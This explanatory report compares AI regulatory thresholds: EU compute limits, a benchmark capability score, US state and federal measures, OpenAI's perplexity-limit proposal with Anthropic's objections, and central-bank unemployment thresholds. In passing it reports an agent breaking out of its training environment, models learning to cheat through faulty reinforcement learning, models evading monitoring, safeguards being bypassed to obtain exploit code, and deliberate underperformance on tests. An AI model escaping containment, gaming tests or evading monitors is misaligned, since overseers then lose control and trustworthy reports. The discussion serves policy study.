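The EU's AI Act already uses a numerical threshold to decide which models need closer testing, but the threshold measures how much computing went into a model's training. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which include models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

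### Duties above the line

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the provider's resulting duties: notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and ensuring cybersecurity. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The provider can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the guidelines, the provider has to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The burden of proof therefore rests on the provider, whereas under most company policies someone has to show that a model is dangerous before the company must act.

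The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output. The criteria also include benchmark results and the number of users. A high benchmark score can therefore support a designation, but no particular score requires one.

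The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. The Commission hasn't done so, and the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

### Why legislators chose compute

The large advantage of training compute over every indicator discussed so far is that a developer knows it before the model exists. Big training runs need months of planning and reserved chips. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, so the deadline falls within about a week of its start. By contrast, METR published its time horizon for Claude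 Mythos Preview a month after the model's release.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute correlates with capability and can be verified by outsiders. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

There are two ways to calculate the figure. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. The other works from the model itself, since training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

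6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

If the two methods give very different results, a regulator has reason to ask questions. But the developer still does the counting, so the Act has no fully external publisher. Outsiders can repeat the calculation only when a developer publishes the inputs, and many don't. Epoch AI then has to infer compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates for models with known compute were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 7 × 10^24 operations could easily appear to be above the threshold.

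### What 10^25 means now

More models cross the threshold each year, because the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold annually between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

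The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which helps providers comply, was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The 33 models came from 12 developers, so that assumption still roughly held in mid-2025.

Over time, developers can get more capability from the same amount of compute. Suppose training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could stay just under 10^25 operations and still match a model that would once have needed 9 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can also add a lot of skill with relatively little compute. It counts towards the total, but DeepSeek used only about 20% of its R1 model's training budget on this stage. Extra compute used when the model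 answers a question doesn't count, because the Act's total covers only compute used before deployment.

The Commission would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient if it wants to keep catching models of a fixed capability, but raise it as training runs grow if it wants to catch only the most advanced models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, with reviews twice a year. Of the models on Epoch AI's list that have a compute estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above that level. But if training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, that growth would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half.

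Raising the threshold also removes the duties attached to older models. This is defensible if society has adapted to those models, which Erben and colleagues consider possible. The argument works poorly for Karnofsky's weapons adviser, because terrorists need only a model that is good enough, not the newest one.

### A capability score for the law

The Act allows the Commission to supplement compute with benchmarks, and the Joint Research Centre has published a proposal for doing so. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 models on four public tests: MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which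 the models differ most. With each test score written as a fraction, the result was

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, giving a combined score of about 0.99 with unrounded weights. The study uses this score as an illustrative threshold and leaves the choice of reference model to the regulator. The approach resembles Epoch's index, but a provider can calculate its own score with simple arithmetic.

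Setting these scores beside Epoch AI's compute figures shows how differently the two rules can classify a model:

| Model | Training compute | Over 10^25? | Capability score | At or over GPT-4o's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably under 10^25 | Probably not | 3.11 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.99 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
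| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.49 | No |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, ranked first among all 33 models, and the compute rule would probably not have covered it. This is strong evidence that by early 2025 the most capable models could no longer be identified by compute.

The capability score has faults too. In the study, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its day, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of space before giving an answer, so a regulator relying on the score would have exempted it. A small change in a benchmark result can also move a model across the threshold. Mistral Large, at 0.94, would have crossed it with two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

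Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be assumed not to have high-impact capabilities and would need no further tests. This is sensible for weak models, but a developer who wants to avoid the law would have to do badly on only one test. To prevent this, they rely partly on reputation. They also propose banning training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and using the regulator's result if it is substantially better than the provider's under the provider's stated method.

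The proposal needs the six-monthly updates it includes. In July 2025, the study already suggested that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. It also recommended adding part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned seven months later.

Like Epoch's index, the score doesn't directly measure the risks the Act is about. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the Act's list of worrying capabilities and tendencies, and argued that such benchmarks were never designed for this purpose. A capability score is also available only after training. The two numbers would work best together, with compute used for early notice and the score used to catch efficient models that a compute threshold would miss. Erben and colleagues also suggest using the score to check declared compute, since the declaration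 may be false if a model performs unusually well for the amount declared.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws set a higher compute threshold and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The most extensive duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to "large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

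New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures. The version the legislature first passed instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and follows the Californian pattern, but it also requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

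Revenue is easy to verify, and using it spares small firms the paperwork, but it is a weaker proxy for danger than compute. A well-funded new laboratory could train one of the world's strongest models before selling anything and so escape the most extensive duties, though New York's original spending test would have covered it.

None of these thresholds directly requires a particular safeguard. In California, for example, a developer that crosses both thresholds must write and publish its own framework, in which it chooses the capability thresholds that will trigger its commitments.

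### Withdrawal without a published number

The federal government has chosen a threshold that the public can't see. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order calls this voluntary and says that it authorises no licensing requirement.

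Ten days later, before that process was due, the Commerce Department used export controls against two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

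The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

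Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

The government acted within three days of the release, faster than any published measure in the earlier cases would have allowed. Everyone already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking, but the government was responding to news of a hole in its safeguards, which no capability score would have shown. Officials with discretion can respond to a danger like this even if nobody thought to write a rule for it.

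But the alarm may have been false. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and without a published standard, outsiders have little to check its account against. A short stop can be reasonable while officials find out how far a bypass reaches, but 19 days is harder to justify if weaker models on sale could do the same thing.

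The order also affected other companies' plans. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers can hardly treat later requests as voluntary. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which makes the motive for the order hard to judge. A published threshold would have helped the government too, by showing that it treated Anthropic like any other developer. The administration finished its framework in August but kept it secret, and in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

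A government can publish a threshold without revealing secret tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules on encryption have long stated the key lengths that bring a product under control, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She wants a similar public screen for AI, based on compute or capability, so that developers know in advance whether to expect a review. Such a screen wouldn't have prevented the June order, which concerned a failed safeguard. Her proposals for written reasons, a right of appeal, and a time limit on keeping a model off sale are more relevant to that case. Once the limit passed, the model would go back on sale unless the government could name a legal ground for keeping it off.

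## OpenAI's proposal for limits based on perplexity, and Anthropic's reply

Legal compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based instead on perplexity, a measure of how well the model has learned to predict text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). Both published figures that AI companies usually keep private.

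### What the loss measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a very large amount of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To test the result, a developer gives the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

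Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model gave the right token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% at three points in a text. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The loss is their average, about 1.03, so the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

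Pachocki thinks this number comes close to measuring what matters most. He believes that most of the methods that turn a model into a useful product only make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

The loss also has practical advantages over a benchmark. Nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and a developer can track the loss during training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But such forecasts can also be made without the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues found that a simple formula could predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to model size stayed fixed.

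The loss should also fall when a developer learns to get more out of each chip, even though its compute figure stays the same. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world.

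### A limit tied to monitoring

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. A lower loss means a better model, so a limit on loss is a minimum. Developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment in which loss is the indicator and better monitoring is the safeguard.

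OpenAI has tracked the number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards it has tested models on some of its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, to which the table adds the corresponding perplexities:

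| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

He doesn't derive the last row from a theory of what a model can do at a given loss, and nobody seems to have such a theory. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins, informed by one company's record.

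METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two joined lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The change affects when work on the monitoring tools has to start. If the tools take nine months to build and have to be ready at 0.70, work has to start at about 0.72 under the old rate but about 0.82 under the new one. OpenAI's models are already below 0.8, so under the new rate work should already have started. A developer that kept to the limit would still be safe if it started late, but it would have to wait at 0.70 until the tools were finished.

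OpenAI's leaders took up the proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles from Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and they back perplexity as the common measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

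They argue that the rules have to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind, the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. But they don't specify a level for the first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for breaking it. Altman also linked the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. By early December, developers had not announced a common limit.

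### How much of the acceleration is real

The factor of seven depends on how METR fits the lines. Other reasonable fits give factors from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the early reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before 2026, so it can't have produced the bend by itself. But if the new tokens were longer and therefore harder to predict,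 it could have hidden some earlier progress, making the line before 2026 look too flat and the acceleration too large.

METR finds that Anthropic's own curve, which comes from different code and different models, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. This is some evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's curve is not purely an artefact. The change is less clear in Anthropic's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost level.

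In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw accepts the jump but gives it a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

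If gw is right, the rate of 0.156 a year may not last, and a developer that used it to plan its safeguards would start earlier than necessary, which is less harmful than starting too late. Pachocki thinks another big burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

### From tokens to bytes

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are not on the same scale, partly because their models may divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer tokens, so it splits the same file into fewer of them. Each token is then harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is just as good. O'Shei (2026) objects to the proposal partly for this reason in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

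This part of the problem has a simple remedy. The total loss over a file is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole file, and that hardly depends on where the tokenizer makes its cuts. Dividing the total by the file's size in bytes, which is the same for everybody, gives

loss per byte = loss per token × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

Suppose two developers test their models on the same file of 12,000 bytes:

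| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Total loss | 3,040 | 2,700 |
| Loss per byte | 0.253 | 0.225 |

B has the higher loss per token but the better model. A limit of 0.80 per token would stop A and let B carry on. To be equally strict with both, the limit would have to be 0.267 per byte, which is 0.80 per token for A but 1.07 for B. (Engineers often divide the loss per byte by ln 2 to express it in bits, which gives 0.37 for A and 0.32 for B.)

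Kaplan cautions that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. Even the slopes can mislead when loss is measured per token. If both models in the example improved by 0.03 per byte in a year, A would report a fall of 0.09 per token and B a fall of 0.12, because B's tokens are longer on average.

### A secret test shared by everyone

Converting to bytes doesn't correct for differences between the texts that companies use. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, and so easier to predict. An outside body could solve this by keeping one secret collection of text and measuring every developer's models on it. Developers couldn't choose text that favors their models or train on the test text, and their results per byte would be comparable. The body would also have to fix how much preceding text each model is given, because models predict better with more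 context.

Getting access to the model would be harder than writing the test. The publisher needs probabilities from the raw pretrained model, and the leading companies generally sell only the finished product. The text would no longer be secret if the publisher sent it to the developer, and the weights might be stolen if the developer sent them out. The most practical arrangement is probably for outside staff to run the test on the company's own machines.

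A shared test also wouldn't reveal whether the developer had handed over its best model. And a single collection of text wouldn't suit every danger, since a model that specialises in biology might predict computer code badly.

Mowshowitz would not wait for a common test, because he thinks the useful information at first is how one company's models change over time. He called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish this information for their own models, and Anthropic did so four days later.

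### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomes the disclosure and is eager to work on shared measures. He wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors) without human oversight. But he thinks loss has three serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out his examples, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

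| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, so the 15.5-point difference between their scores on Anthropic's index must have arisen after pretraining. Before Claude Opus 4.5, scores on the index were rising by about that much each year, so the loss did not reflect about a year's progress. Ranking models by loss can also put them in the wrong order. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

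Pachocki acknowledges at least part of the gap. He notes that letting a model reason at length before answering does not lower its perplexity, and his limits would also use other measurements. Mowshowitz agrees that loss misses "at least half the picture" but still finds it highly useful.

The two kinds of measure have now disagreed in both directions, which is good evidence for using both. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, although OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026 the loss began to fall steeply, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one by METR shows a break then. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ both in how well they predict and in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that the balance between the two has shifted. If they are right, a limit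 on the index alone could miss a jump in pretraining, just as a limit on loss missed o1.

Kaplan's second objection is that the number would be very easy to game. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, explains that a developer could train a model in a way that made the loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, it might hold back much of its programming data until after the official end of pretraining. The loss on code would stay above the limit, but the finished model could still be excellent at programming. Changing the format of the test could have a similar effect.

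This is a more serious weakness than the gaming of Chatbot Arena, because customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss. A developer can make that number look worse without losing publicity.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so a badly designed exercise can teach it to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

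The objection is plausible, though the evidence for it is weaker than for the first. Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and writes that there isn't yet a solid science of alignment. The objection also applies mainly to a limit based only on loss. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors, so Kaplan isn't simply attacking a measure on which the company does badly, and a strict limit might well have constrained Anthropic too.

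### Several measures, and someone to take them

Kaplan proposes to track several things alongside the loss:

- the model's overall capability once training is complete
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic would share its data with OpenAI and others, and keep working with outside evaluators who check the developers' efforts.

A commitment that uses more than one measure has to specify what happens when they disagree. If the loss limit is 0.89 and the index limit is 145, GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. A rule that applies when either limit is crossed catches both models, while a rule that requires both to be crossed catches neither. The first rule is harder to game, because a developer would have to keep every measure from crossing its limit, but each extra measure adds false alarms. Kaplan's second and third measures are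 also closer to the danger that worries him than any general score, because a model that is good at hiding its actions from monitors is a problem even if its loss is unremarkable.

Someone outside the company still has to take these measurements, or at least check them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and has since begun working with them. The White House Accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

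Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes evaluators from several organisations who would have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor a few key numbers, such as the share of AI research done by AI.

This would solve several of the earlier problems. Evaluators inside the company could test a model that nobody outside can use, run a secret test without handing over its text, and notice if programming data had been moved to a later stage of training. They might also see a result within days. But they depend on the company for access, and they may not be able to publish everything they find. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, though METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the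 hidden material.

For the limit to work as a trigger, the evaluator would also need the right to publish whether the measure has crossed it. Otherwise, the public would again have to take the company's word.

### Limits on time and computing power

Both companies have already slowed down without an agreed number. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of its closed training environment in September. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Some of the rules now under discussion would also work without a capability score.

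In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with a speed limit on self-improvement. After finishing a new model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law.

The effect depends on how long it takes to build a model. Suppose work on each new model can't begin until the previous one is available to help. The number of models a company can build in a year is then 365 divided by the building time plus the wait:

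| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The wait matters most when AI makes research very fast, which is the case the rule is meant for. With a 90-day wait, a company could build no more than about four generations a year, even if building each one took no time. With a 14-day wait the maximum is 26, so Anthropic's present rule would do little to stop a runaway process. The real slowdown would also be smaller than in the table, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

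A developer can't game a waiting period the way it can game a score, and an evaluator with access to internal records could check when staff first used a model for research. Disputes are likely over what counts as a new model, since a company might update one continually and never declare it finished. The rule also delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, and the delay makes a dangerous model safer only if the company uses the time to test it and fix what it finds.

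The AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI might develop, favours a cap on the computing power that companies may use for research. The cap would cover experiments as well as the final training runs that the laws count, and companies could still use the rest of their chips to serve customers. Anthropic already wants evaluators to monitor how it divides its computing power, among other numbers. But as with the legal thresholds, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient.

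The choice between these rules depends largely on how much time safety work needs. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that many years of slower progress are needed. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement to slow down. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

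A wait of 60 to 90 days is reasonable if a few months of testing can make each model safe. If Lifland is right that this takes years, the wait is much too short, and so is any limit that developers could lift as soon as their monitoring passes a first milestone.

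## The unemployment thresholds of the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England

In the early 2010s, two central banks tied promises about interest rates to unemployment figures, which government statisticians produce and the banks could not adjust to suit themselves. In December 2012, the US Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its rate near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5%. The Bank of England made a similar promise in August 2013, with a threshold of 7%. Both banks thought unemployment would take years to fall to the threshold, but it did so much sooner in both countries.

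### Why promise anything?

A central bank usually fights a recession by cutting its short-term interest rate. By the end of 2008, the Fed had cut its rate almost to zero. The rate couldn't go much lower, because people can hold cash instead of accepting a negative return.

But most borrowers take out loans that last for years, and the price of a long loan depends on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be over the life of the loan. If the short-term rate is zero this year and lenders expect 2% next year, a two-year loan costs about 1% a year plus the lender's margin. If the central bank promises to keep the rate at zero next year too, and lenders believe it, the loan becomes cheaper today.

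Economists call such promises forward guidance. In a speech, *Economic Conditions and Conditionality* (2013), Charles Evans, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explained the theory that a central bank that can't cut its rate below zero in a slump should make up for it by keeping the rate low for longer than usual in the recovery. But by the time the recovery comes, the bank has already had the benefit of its promise and may prefer to raise rates at the usual time. Haberis, Harrison and Waldron write on the Bank of England's staff blog that, as a result, the more powerful a promise would be if people believed it, the less likely they are to believe it.

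The Fed began with vague wording and then gave dates. In August 2011 it expected to keep rates very low until at least mid-2013, and by September 2012 it had moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. A date is easy to understand but doesn't show what the bank will do if the economy does better or worse than expected. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) adds that when a bank moves its date for good reasons, people may think it has broken a promise.

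### The Evans rule

Evans proposed a condition instead of a date. In a London speech, *The Fed's dual mandate responsibilities and challenges facing US monetary policy* (2011), he suggested holding the rate near zero until unemployment, then 9.1%, fell to 7.5% or perhaps 7%. The promise would lapse if medium-term inflation reached 3%.

He justified these numbers with a formula that economists often use to describe a central bank's aims. The Fed has a legal duty to pursue both stable prices and high employment, and the formula adds up how badly it is missing each:

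L = (π − 2)² + (u − 6)².

Here π is inflation and u is unemployment, both in per cent. The Fed's inflation goal was 2%, and Evans's cautious estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate was 6%. At 9% unemployment, the second term equals 9, the same as the first term at 5% inflation. Evans said that any central banker would react to 5% inflation "as if their hair was on fire", and he thought 9% unemployment deserved the same reaction.

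Evans derived the equal weights on inflation and unemployment, which may look generous to the unemployed, from a cautious starting point in which a gap in output counts only a quarter as much as a gap in inflation. By a common rule of thumb, one extra point of unemployment goes with two points of lost output. Because the gaps are squared, the two becomes a four, which cancels the quarter and gives unemployment the same weight as inflation.

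The formula also gives a loss for reaching each limit: 1 for 3% inflation, 2.25 for 7.5% unemployment, and 1 for 7% unemployment. Reaching 3% inflation is therefore as bad as reaching 7% unemployment. In November 2012 Evans moved to limits of 6.5% unemployment and 2.5% inflation, which are also equally bad, at 0.25 each. He gave a more practical reason for the change. According to The Bond Buyer's *Evans Wants FFR Near Zero Until Jobless Rate 6.5%*, he argued that with inflation tame, the Fed shouldn't undo its progress just because unemployment had reached 6.9%. No AI developer has published a comparable calculation for a benchmark score, which would require estimating how bad a missed danger and a needless safeguard would each be.

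Some economists objected to tying interest rates to unemployment at all, because much of it may have causes a central bank can't fix. If workers lacked the skills employers wanted, unemployment might never fall to 7%, and the Fed would hold rates at zero while prices climbed. The inflation limit was meant to guard against this.

Evans mentioned in *Managing monetary policy risks* (2012) that he had been the only dissenter at the Fed's last two meetings of 2011. A year later his colleagues adopted his revised numbers. On 12 December, the Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, its forecast of inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable. Jeffrey Lacker, of the Richmond Fed, voted against, partly because he disagreed with how the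 statement described the conditions for keeping the rate low.

Only the unemployment condition relied on an external publisher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, calculates the rate from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households and normally publishes it about three weeks after the week the survey covers. The inflation condition relied on the Fed's own forecast, a difference that mattered in 2021.

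### A threshold and not a trigger

Evans had called his numbers "triggers" in 2011, but by February 2013 he said that 6.5% was "a threshold and not a trigger". It was a review threshold, in the terms used for AI commitments. While unemployment was above 6.5% and inflation was under control, the Fed expected to keep its interest rate near zero. Below 6.5%, it would consider the whole economy before deciding whether to raise the rate. If inflation was uncomfortably low at that point, for example, Evans would still keep the rate near zero.

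The Bank of England defends this flexibility by arguing that no single number sums up an economy and nobody can foresee every way unemployment might reach a given level. An automatic rise in interest rates could therefore come at a bad time. The Bank also admits that flexibility leaves people less sure what will happen once unemployment reaches the threshold, so the promise may have less effect than a true trigger would.

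Crossing the threshold released the Fed from its promise, whereas under most AI commitments it obliges the developer to add safeguards. A crossing that came too early therefore did limited harm, since the Fed could carry on as before. An AI developer whose model crossed a threshold too early would have to build safeguards or withdraw a product.

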